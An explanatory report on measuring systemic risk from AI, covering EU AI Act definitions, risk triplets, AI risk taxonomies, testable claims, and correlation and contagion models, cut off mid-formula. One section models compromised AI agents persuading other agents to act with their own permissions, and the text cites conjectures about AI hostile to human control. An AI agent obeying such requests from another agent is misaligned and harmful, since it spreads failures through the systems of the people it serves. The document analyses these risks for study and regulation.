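# Quantifying Systemic Risk from AI: Failure Probabilities, Impact Distributions and Testable Claims

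## What systemic risk from AI means and what it takes to measure it

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk of harm that spreads through a whole market, infrastructure or society, or hits many parts of it at once. A chatbot that gives one bank customer bad advice causes an ordinary loss. If half the banks in a country rely on that chatbot and it gives all their customers the same bad advice at the same time, the loss is systemic. The idea comes from finance, and European Union law on AI has also used it since 2024, with a narrower meaning.

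Most of the discussion concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions or write software. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. A few companies supply the same models to many users, so a single fault can appear in many places. Agents add another problem, because they can make a mistaken transaction or delete the wrong file before anyone has checked their work.

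Researchers have published many classifications of these dangers. Measuring the dangers also requires estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and stating those estimates in a form that later observations could contradict.

### Two meanings of the term

Economists developed the concept of systemic risk by studying bank runs. In the 1930s the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system, and the crisis of 2008 made the subject central to policy again. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the definitions that came out of this history. One of the most cited, by Kaufman and Scott, is the probability of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in its individual parts. Schwarcz, writing after 2008, emphasised how an event causes successive losses along a chain of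 institutions or markets. Under both definitions, the risk depends on the links between banks and the exposures they share, not on how sophisticated any single bank is.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, instead defines systemic risk in terms of individual models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. A general-purpose model performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many different products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more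 than 10^25 elementary calculations.

A good deal hangs on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- The whole category of risk must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Hardly any category would pass, since older models can also assist a cyberattack or spread disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with lesser ones.
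- The risk must come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if older models have them too. This would let in almost everything, including ordinary factual errors.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the second reading fits the law best, though they would prefer a more open one. They also think the legislators made a conceptual mistake, because the definition excludes any danger that is equally large with old and new models, however large it is. Their examples include image generators well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance for providers take the narrow view as given. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they write that they assumed while drafting that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic risk rules. Part of this disagreement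 is about whom to regulate. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislator may reasonably limit the duties to a few large providers, but they want the law to state that limit separately from its definition of the risk.

Two invented cases show how much this difference matters for measurement. In both, twenty lenders use AI to approve loans, and each lender's system fails on one day in a hundred. In the first case, the failures are independent, and ten or more systems fail on the same day about once in 600 trillion days. In the second, all twenty lenders have bought the same model, and it fails for all of them together on one day in a hundred. Testing any single lender's system would show a 1% failure rate in either case. The cases differ in correlation, the tendency of failures to happen together, and measuring it requires observing many systems on the same occasions.

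In the second case, a new model might help criminals break into a hospital's network. Suppose an attempt succeeds 2 times in 100 with last year's models and 6 times in 100 with the new one. Under the EU definition, the relevant quantity is the difference of four percentage points, called uplift. Researchers measure it by comparing attackers who have the new model with attackers who do not. The number of other organisations using the model does not affect that comparison. If the twenty lenders' shared model were old and cheap, their joint failure would probably not count as systemic under the Act.

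Hacker and colleagues propose a framework that covers both cases. They give four criteria for calling a risk systemic: the scale of the damage, harm to the collective beyond the sum of individual harms, the possibility that the harm is irreversible, and complexity that lets failures cascade unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise.

- **Single model.** Hundreds of products run on one model, so a bias in its output turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation together.
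- **Several models.** Institutions use different models with similar training data or design, and these err in the same direction at the same time. In a financial market this can look like herding.
- **Model and platform.** A social network or search engine amplifies what a model produces. The authors point to the sexual images of people, made without their consent, that the chatbot Grok generated at scale on the platform X.
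- **Model and institution.** A police force, court or bank builds a model into its decisions, and old biases harden into policy.

The framework shows where to look for risk, and its first two levels correspond closely to the lenders' problem, but it doesn't assign a probability or loss to any level. The EU's guidance leaves some room for the financial meaning. The appendix to the Future of Life Institute's copy lists "compounding or cascading" as one of six contributing characteristics of a systemic risk, while the link to high-impact capabilities is essential.

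### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Under either meaning, a measurement of risk needs a definition of what it should contain. The standard one comes from Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, engineers who worked on nuclear safety. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario forms a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩ with its probability and damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. For the lenders, one triplet might be a faulty update that makes the shared model misread income data at all twenty firms (s), with a probability of 1 in 50 per year (p) and a cost of €200 million (x). The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which covers p and x but not s.

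A full set of triplets gives a probability distribution, which is a list of all possible outcomes with a probability for each. When the outcomes are sizes of harm, it is called an impact distribution. Its tail covers the rare, very large losses. Analysts often plot the distribution as a curve that shows, for each size of loss, the chance of a loss at least that large.

The expected loss, which is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, reduces the curve to one number but doesn't show how large a single loss could be. Suppose Risk A consists of 100 small incidents every year at €100,000 each, so it costs €10 million a year. Risk B is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a single €10 billion loss, so its expected loss is also €10 million a year. A company with €1 billion in reserves can pay for Risk A out of its yearly budget, but the loss from Risk B would be ten times its reserves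 and would bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability *times* consequence for this reason, since the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Their objection matters especially for systemic risk, because correlation can change the tail without changing the average. The twenty lenders, for example, have an average of 0.2 breakdowns a day whether or not they share a model.

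### Chance and lack of knowledge

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty, chance variation and lack of knowledge. If a language model fails on average once in 1,000 requests, there is a 37% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 requests and a 26% chance of two or more. Further study can't remove this chance variation. Usually, though, nobody knows the failure rate, which might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. More testing reduces that uncertainty.

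A single headline figure can obscure the distinction. An estimate of "2% a year" may rest on decades of stable records, or it may be the midpoint between experts who think the danger is close to zero and experts who put it at 4%. In the second case, further research could change the estimate a lot, and anyone deciding now should know that. Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of risk curves instead of one, so that the gaps between the curves show how little the analyst knows.

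Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to produce such a spread. Suppose criminals will attempt between 50 and 500 serious attacks on a sector next year, and between 0.1% and 2% of the attempts will succeed. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the two and records the result, then repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The results lie between 0.05 and 10 expected successes, and their distribution shows which values are more plausible given the inputs. The method adds no evidence, so running more draws does not correct a badly guessed range. It can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If better tools increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, drawing the two values separately makes the worst years look rarer than they are.

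Whether stated probabilities can be trusted depends on their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will occur. This is easy to check for rain, but a direct check for events with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would require thousands of comparable forecasts.

### The legal demand for estimates

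Until recently AI companies could leave such questions to academics. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which describes one way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models that carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence that resembles the triplet of 1981. Providers identify a model's systemic risks and develop scenarios for each. They then model the risk, which the chapter's glossary defines as specifying the pathways by which it might materialise. Their central duty is then to "estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." They must judge whether the result is acceptable, may go ahead with the model only if it is, and must report the estimates to the AI Office, the part of the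 Commission that supervises these models. The chapter also requires providers to forecast when future models will reach higher levels of risk.

The duty leaves providers considerable freedom in how they estimate risk. Estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the examples in the text range from a one-word score such as "moderate", which is very hard to prove wrong, to a grid that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A provider could therefore comply without publishing or even calculating a number. The chapter does not prescribe a method either. It requires methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the glossary ties to the forefront of relevant research, so how demanding the obligation is depends on how good the available methods are. Even so, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes risk modelling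 and estimation as a major advance on what companies do now, since they often overlook the modelling step.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties bind every provider of a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the Safety and Security chapter. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code's stated objectives include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

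The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order providers to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their specific duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

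### Few precedents and changing systems

Companies that try to answer with numbers face a problem that legislation cannot solve, which is that the events that matter most have happened rarely or never. Risk B, for example, is a €10 billion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, so ten years without such a loss are 99% likely. If the true chance were ten times higher, at 1 in 100, ten years without a loss would still be 90% likely. A decade without a loss is therefore barely enough to distinguish between two risks whose expected losses are €10 million and €100 million a year.

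A ten-year record of AI failures would mostly describe systems no longer in use, because companies replace their models, change the safeguards and connect the models to new tools. Earthquake and flood insurers also estimate the risk of rare disasters, but the ground and rivers change far more slowly than software does.

In a recital to the Code, Samwald and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle for systemic risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Providers must also add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It should also take account of how accurate similar past assessments have been. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic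 risk" but does not specify its size.

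## What literature reviews can show, and how to turn their claims into tests

A company that must estimate the risks of its model first needs a list of what could go wrong. Researchers have compiled several long lists, mostly from secondary literature, meaning reviews, taxonomies and frameworks that report other people's findings or ideas without adding data. These lists are a sensible place to look for scenarios, but they contain very little about probability or damage, so anyone who wants to estimate either has to go back to the original studies, if there are any.

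### How researchers compiled the lists

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched three academic databases for documents that mention artificial intelligence together with a phrase such as "catastrophic risk" or "societal impact". They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened all the titles and abstracts, settled their disagreements by discussion and kept 112. After a closer check they dropped another 26, mostly because the texts did not discuss risks, which left 86.

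Uuk and colleagues read the 86 papers quickly and drew up 13 categories of systemic risk, including loss of control, damage to democracy, economic disruption and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, which are conditions that could lead to harm, such as dependence on a few providers or people's tendency to trust automated advice too much. Both lists are alphabetical. Uuk and colleagues call their work "purely descriptive" and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible.

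This neutrality affects how to read the categories, because the review treats observed events and conjectures alike as passages that name a risk. For example, Uuk and colleagues quote from the 86 documents both an observation that fake pornography made with AI has already appeared online and an argument that some future AI systems will probably be self-aware and hostile to human control.

The AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is another step removed from the evidence because it collects classifications of risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe searches that produced 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, based on the researchers' earlier choices, so they could stop screening after 7,945. They selected 43 documents and later added 31 that experts had recommended, for a total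 of 74. They then extracted the categories and subcategories of risk from these documents, keeping the original wording where they could, which gave 1,725 entries.

The database has 1,725 entries but far fewer different dangers. If one framework lists "privacy risks" with a subcategory for leaks of personal data, and a second framework also lists leaks, the database gains three entries. Slattery and colleagues fit most of the entries into 24 subdomains. When they classified the entries by cause, they discarded 87 that did not describe a risk, such as the heading "Governance - Regulation".

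Their selection rules also exclude most measurements. A document had to propose a classification of risks that applies across industries and places, and it could not cover just one category of risk. Even a careful experiment on how often one kind of failure occurs would not have qualified. Of the documents included, 32 say little or nothing about their method, 20 are narrative reviews of other literature and only 7 are systematic reviews. Just 12 define risk.

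*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) is a more specialised framework that covers only dangers that arise when AI agents interact. It collects examples from the literature and adds two invented scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the grid scenario, herding among trading agents makes energy prices swing. This mechanism seems plausible, but the study was designed to identify and categorise risks, not to estimate how likely they are.

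### What the counts measure

A figure such as "1,725 risks" or "named in 75% of frameworks" measures how often authors name a risk, which depends on what they had read, what worried them and when they were writing. That frequency has no fixed relation to how likely the harm is or how large it would be. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks, which include cascading failures among interacting AI systems, in only 7% of the frameworks. This more likely reflects how few AI agents there were to write about until recently than a low probability of harm. Treating the 7% as a probability would rank the failure that most resembles a banking crisis near the bottom of the list. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks.

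The counts are still useful for finding gaps. The average framework in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relied on one framework would typically overlook two thirds of them. Reviews help identify the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet of scenario, probability and damage, but they don't estimate the probability or the damage.

Search terms are a less visible limit. Uuk and colleagues searched for phrases such as "systemic risk" and "existential harm", and they acknowledge that they may have missed important terms. A paper that measures whether two models make the same mistakes may use none of these phrases, so the search could miss it, even though the twenty lenders in the earlier example would need that kind of data.

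### How one source comes to look like many

Even a count of authors can mislead if they all copied from the same source. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) documented a clear case in *Misinformation by Omission*, which examined 100 news articles that Google News returned for a search on ChatGPT's energy consumption. Of these, 53 reported that a request to ChatGPT uses 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much energy as a Google search. Only 5 explicitly called for transparency or caution about such figures.

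Luccioni and colleagues traced the number to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. An article published later that year multiplied Google's figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten to get about 3 watt-hours. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google's figure came from a blog post from 2009, when search engines worked quite differently. All 53 articles therefore rely on the same second-hand remark and outdated measurement.

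Citations can fail together, as the lenders' loan systems can. Suppose any one study has a 30% chance of being wrong. Ten independent studies that support a claim will all be wrong about 6 times in a million, but ten papers that support it by citing the same study will all be wrong 30% of the time.

Academic reviews have a milder version of this problem. The 74 documents in the MIT repository include the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues and at least four of the 86 documents that the taxonomy draws on. One of those four is a review of dangers from artificial general intelligence, so an idea from an article it covers can enter the repository both directly from the review and through the taxonomy. A team led by Laura Weidinger at Google DeepMind wrote three of the 74 documents, and Slattery and colleagues also used the team's 2022 list as the starting point for their own domains. The repository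 also includes the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which in turn cites the repository, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page.

A catalogue that aims to be complete should include overlapping sources, but it would be a mistake to treat its entries as independent confirmations.

### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

To find out what a general statement in a review rests on, a reader can work backwards from it:

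1. Follow each citation, and the citations in the cited work, until they reach someone who collected data, ran an experiment, built a model or offered an opinion.
2. Count the independent origins. Two papers that analyse the same data count once.
3. Sort the origins by type: observed data, experiment, model or opinion.
4. Compare the original wording with the review's. Look for a "may" that has disappeared, or a result about one group that has become a result about everyone.
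5. Ask whether the finding transfers to present systems, which may have different capabilities, safeguards and users.
6. Restate the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence that is left.

Sorting evidence by type is useful because each type supports different conclusions. Records show what happened, though often not why. Experiments can isolate a cause, but only under the conditions the experimenter chose. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions. An expert's opinion may be the best guide available for something that has never happened, but repeating it doesn't make it data.

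Checking whether a claim is worded accurately is different from checking whether it applies to other cases, as another number from Luccioni and colleagues illustrates. In 2019 Emma Strubell, a co-author of the 2025 article, worked with other colleagues to estimate the emissions of an automated search for the best model design, which takes an unusually large amount of computation. Their estimate was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about what five cars emit in their lifetimes. Many people later took this for the footprint of training AI models in general, although the same 2019 paper reported training runs that emitted as little as 12 kilograms. The popular claim was therefore far too broad from the start. For the largest models the figure is now too low, since Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about forty times the 2019 estimate.

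### A worked case: AI fakes and trust

In their introduction, Uuk and colleagues write that researchers "have found" a general loss of trust as a result of AI-made fakes on the internet, and they give one citation for this. The claim matters for systemic risk because a loss of trust could harm a whole society without any identifiable victim.

The citation leads to Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, a response to the public consultation on the draft AI Act. They wanted the law to cover harms to society as well as to individuals. As an example, they wrote that AI-generated fakes "may reduce overall trust in scientific information" and so cause further harm. They gave no data or source for this, so the claim rests on their opinion.

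The wording also changed between the consultation response and the review, from a possibility about trust in scientific information to a finding about trust overall. Uuk and colleagues use the sentence only as background. The consultation response is not one of their 86 documents, and the taxonomy doesn't depend on it. But a reader who cited the review for this claim would add a third source to a chain in which nobody had measured it.

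A bad citation doesn't make a claim false, so the next step is to look for direct evidence. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues) reports a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The trial's public registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), describes the design. Readers in the treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to guess which picture in each pair was real and which was AI-generated. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

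The exercise lowered trust in news, including trust in the newspaper itself, by 0.1 standard deviations. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving an average reader from the 50th to about the 46th percentile if trust scores follow a bell curve. Campante and colleagues found that the same readers then used the newspaper more. Daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately after the treatment, and subscriber retention was 1.1% higher after five months. They suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even if readers trust all news a little less. A fall in measured trust is therefore not necessarily harmful.

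A second, independent experiment found a similar effect on trust. *Echoes of Doubt* tested short videos online with 897 Canadian adults. The videos explained how people can use generative AI to make political disinformation or art. They made participants more inclined to call online news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

Both experiments changed how aware people were of AI fakes, but neither varied how many fakes people met in daily life. They also concern news, while Clarke and colleagues wrote about science. The two experiments, run in two countries, support a much narrower claim than the one in the review: readers who are reminded how hard AI fakes are to spot report slightly less trust in news than readers who get no reminder. Their subject is recent enough to be relevant to current image generators, but they can't show whether fakes are lowering trust across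 a society.

### The parts of a testable claim

The broader claim can still become testable if someone specifies the six parts that a testable claim needs. The example here is trust, and the values are illustrative.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | The average score on a fixed survey question about trust in news falls |
| Population | Among whom, or in which systems | Adults in Germany who read news online |
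| Period | Over what time | Two years |
| Comparison | Relative to what | Similar adults who encounter fewer AI fakes |
| Threshold | How large a difference is enough | At least 0.1 standard deviations |
| Contrary result | What would count against the claim | A difference clearly below 0.1, in a study large enough to detect one |

Researchers can easily forget the comparison group. Without one, they could attribute a fall in trust in news over the two years to AI when a political scandal caused it. They also have to set the threshold before anyone sees the data, or they can call any difference large enough.

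A claim that uses "could" usually doesn't specify a result that would contradict it. No survey result can contradict "AI could reduce trust", for example. Such a claim can be a reason to run a survey, but it can't be reported as the finding. A contrary result also needs enough data behind it. If a survey of fifty people finds no difference, that is very weak evidence against an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, just as a decade without a disaster is weak evidence against a very small annual risk of one.

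Making a claim precise narrows it. People worry about trust in society, for example, but a survey question put to German news readers captures only part of that. Testing a broad worry usually means splitting it into several narrow claims, some of which may turn out true and others false.

### Four claims to test

Many claims in the reviews are worth turning into tests. Four of them, or closely related claims, cover the main ingredients of systemic risk: correlation, instability, the tail and uplift.

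| Claim | Full wording | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Models from different developers share errors more than chance predicts | Take pairs of language models from different developers, on the market in the same year, and give both the same questions. On average across the pairs, both models are wrong on the same question more often than independent errors would produce, by more than sampling error can explain | Joint errors are no more frequent than independence predicts, in a test large enough to show a difference |
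| B. More, or more capable, AI agents make a market less stable | Over a fixed trading period, adding AI agents to a market, or replacing them with more capable ones, raises price volatility or the frequency of crashes by at least 10% compared with the same market without the change | The measure chosen in advance clearly rises by less than 10%, or falls |
| C. A few incidents account for most harm | Among all AI incidents with a known loss in a given record, over at least one full year, the costliest 5% account for more than half of the total loss | The costliest 5% account for half or less |
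| D. AI raises expected yearly cyber damage by a stated factor | In a named group of organisations, the expected damage from cyberattacks in one year is at least F times what it would be if attackers had no AI, where F is a number above 1 chosen in advance | The estimated ratio lies below F, even after allowing for uncertainty |

Claim A comes from an entry on "algorithmic monoculture" in the list by Uuk and colleagues, who warn that the dominance of particular models could amplify risks "if these models fail". Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and another on 20%. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 20 questions out of 1,000, or 2%. With sampling error, the count would usually fall between about 11 and 29, so 60 joint errors would be strong evidence for the claim.

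Finding that models fail on the same questions would not show why they do. Models that have nothing in common can still fail together because some questions are harder than others. The cause matters little to a bank that hopes a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, because the protection is weaker either way, but it matters a lot to a regulator deciding whether to demand more variety among developers. A stricter test is whether the models choose the same wrong answer. If a question has three equally tempting wrong options, two models that both err would choose the same one by chance a third of the time.

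The list entry for claim B is that AI "may contribute to increased market volatility" by speeding up transactions. The claim covers both the number of agents and their capability, which could have different effects. Many simple agents might destabilise a market that a few capable ones would calm. A fair test therefore changes the number of agents or their capability, but not both at once. Researchers also have to state beforehand whether they will judge stability by price swings or by crashes, and what counts as a crash, because with enough measures to choose from, one will nearly always rise by 10%. In a simulated banking system, the equivalent of a crash is a bank run.

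Claim C has no direct counterpart in the reviews, but it touches on a disagreement about whether systemic risks are gradual or sudden. Uuk and colleagues conclude that they are usually gradual and cumulative, more like climate change than an accident. Darius and colleagues allow for both, giving a blackout as a sudden example and social polarisation as a slow one. If every incident caused the same loss, the worst 5% would account for 5% of the total, so Claim C's threshold of one half requires losses to be highly concentrated. The losses must be in a single unit, because adding deaths to euros would require assigning a monetary value to a life.

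Gaps in the record can make losses look more evenly spread than they are. If many small incidents go unreported, the costliest 5% of the shorter list includes fewer of the large ones. The same distortion can occur if companies settle their largest losses in secret. Slow harms seldom appear as incidents, so support for claim C would be little evidence for or against the view of Uuk and colleagues about gradual damage.

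In their summary of the literature, Slattery and colleagues give the loose version of claim D, that AI tools can lead to "more frequent, more severe, and more precise cyber attacks", but they don't say how large the increase is. If F is 2 and the baseline is €100 million a year, the claim requires an expected loss of at least €200 million a year. The baseline assumes that only attackers lack AI. Removing AI from defenders too would answer a different question and might give a smaller factor, or even one below 1.

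Nobody can observe the same year both with and without AI. Recorded losses could double because more companies reported them or because one rare attack succeeded, and they could stay flat while the expected loss rose. Evidence for claim D therefore has to come from comparing attackers with and without AI, and from models that convert the difference into financial losses.

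## Mathematical models of shared failure and contagion

Before anyone has collected data on the four claims, probability models show how much a little correlation or contagion can change the size of a joint failure.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppose N systems each fail on a given day with probability p, and every pair of systems has the same correlation r. When r is 0, one system's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails, and when r is 1, they always fail together. The average share of systems that fail is p whatever the value of r, but r affects how far the share on a particular day tends to be from p.

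*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. Each system has a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r·p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the share that fails:

p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

As N grows, the term (1 − r)/N shrinks but r does not change. Suppose 1,000 systems each fail on 1% of days, so an average of ten fail per day. If r = 0, the standard deviation of the daily share that fail, which is the typical distance from the average, is about 0.3 percentage points, and on most days between 4 and 16 systems fail. If r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3.2 points, ten times as much. With a million systems, it would fall to 0.01 points for independent systems, but only from 3.16 to 3.15 points for the correlated ones.

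The same formula gives the effective number, which is how many independent systems would have the same variance as the correlated group. The share failing among n independent systems has variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

For 1,000 systems with r = 0.1, the effective number is 9.9, and adding more systems cannot raise it above 1/r, which is 10. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows this limit in practice. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same language model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten to twenty ratings raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

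The formula's result depends on which correlation is used. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models. Models also agree when they are all correct, so this figure overstates how much they share mistakes.

A different confusion can arise with factor models, which analysts of credit risk have long used. In the version in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each model j has a hidden score

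Z_j = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξ_j

where U is a random influence that all the models share and ξ_j is one that affects only model j. The model errs when its score crosses a threshold. Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and for rare failures it is much larger than the correlation between the failures themselves. With a 1% failure rate, a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to an r of only about 0.024. Anyone who put 0.2 into the formula for the effective number would get a limit of 5, when the correct limit is about 40.

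Even accurate values of p and r don't determine how likely very large failures are. Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 systems, both with p = 1% and r = 0.1, show why. In the first, all 1,000 systems fail together on about one day in 1,000, and about nine fail on any other day. In the second, nothing fails on 91% of days, and on the other 9% each system has an independent 11% chance of failing, so the group almost never loses more than 150 systems at once. A regulator who knew only p and r could not tell the groups apart, although only the first has a realistic chance of failing completely.

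If nobody knows how the failures depend on each other, the best available answer is a range. *A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk* (Pal, Duan and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds for the total losses of companies hit by a cyberattack. Similarly, if twenty lenders each fail on 1% of days, as in the earlier example, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. Only evidence about joint failures, such as a test of claim A, can narrow that range.

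### Contagion between systems

Systems can also fail one after another, because a failure in one causes failures in those that depend on it. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next round and R² in the round after that. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This comes to 2 failures when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Once R passes 1, the sum has no finite value, and a cascade can either die out early by chance or keep growing until few unaffected systems are left.

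*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a preliminary monograph by Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board, applies this to AI agents. It gives only their own views. They write R as c × q, where c is the average number of other agents each agent is linked to, for example by a shared password or tool, and q is the chance that a failure crosses a link. With 20 links per agent, R is 0.8 if q is 4% and 1.2 if q is 6%, so a modest change in q can move a group of agents from small cascades to large ones.

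Above the threshold, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the agents, which solves

S = 1 − e^(−RS)

The large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents at R = 1.2 and 80% at R = 2. This share, S, is also the chance that a failure in one randomly chosen agent sets off the large outbreak, so at R = 1.2 about 69% of initial failures die out before causing one. A few harmless incidents would therefore be weak evidence that R is below 1.

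The result suggests two protections. Using different models may lower q, because a fault in one may not affect another. Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits how far a cascade can spread. With R = 2 and four equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most about 20% of all agents. Isolation doesn't protect against a common cause, such as a faulty update, that affects every group at once.

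Nagaraj and Lee assume that any two agents are equally likely to be linked, that failures cross links independently, and that the number of agents is very large. Their simulations with 4,000 agents matched the formula to within about half a percentage point on average, but the simulations used the same assumptions, so the match only checks the algebra. Real networks often have hubs, such as one password store that thousands of agents use. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on such details.

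They also consider agents that persuade each other. A compromised agent might send another agent a plausible request, which the second agent carries out with its own legitimate permissions. If each agent can address c′ others and a request succeeds with probability a, the threshold of 1 applies to the sum cq + c′a. A company could measure a cq of 0.8, conclude that its agents are safe, and miss a c′a of 0.4 that takes the total to 1.2. Adding the two is valid only if a persuaded agent then spreads failures by both routes. If it can only pass on the persuasion, the threshold applies to the larger of the two numbers, and this company would be safe.

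Common causes and contagion are hard to tell apart in records that give only totals. Ten lenders that fail on the same day may have received the same bad update, or one may have passed corrupted data to the other nine. Nagaraj and Lee think more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would have to deliberately vary the links between agents and see whether joint failures become rarer.

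### Measuring the tail

Groups with the same average can have very different tails, so financial analysts use measures that focus on the worst outcomes. One is value at risk (VaR), the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least τ, where L is the loss and τ is a chosen probability. If τ is 99%, the chance of a loss greater than VaR is at most 1%.

VaR ignores the size of losses beyond that point. Risk B from the first section, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing €10 billion, has a 99% VaR of zero. Expected shortfall (ES) corrects this by averaging the worst 1 − τ of outcomes:

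ES_τ = 1/(1 − τ) × the integral of VaR_u for u from τ to 1

For Risk B, the worst 1% of years includes the 0.1% in which the disaster happens, so the expected shortfall at the 99% level is €10 billion × 0.1%/1%, or €1 billion.

The VaR of a combination of risks can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent lenders each have a 0.6% chance per year of losing €100 million. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one of them has a loss is about 1.2%, so their combined VaR is €100 million. The expected shortfall of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls.

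Both measures describe one stream of losses. To study how one institution's trouble relates to the whole system, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, use the value at risk of the financial system under the condition that a particular bank is in distress. In symbols, CoVaR is the amount x for which

P(system loss ≤ x | bank i in distress) = τ

The bank's contribution, often written ΔCoVaR, is this amount minus the system's VaR when the bank is in its median state. If the two are €18 billion and €10 billion, the contribution is €8 billion. This doesn't prove that the bank caused the extra losses, since a fall in house prices could hurt the bank and the system together. Adrian and Brunnermeier report that a forward-looking version calculated for the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of realised ΔCoVaR during the 2007–2009 crisis.

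Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, reverse the condition and ask how much capital a bank would lack if the whole market fell. They use a fall of more than 10% within a month. Their formula is

SRISK = k·D − (1 − k)·W·(1 − LRMES)

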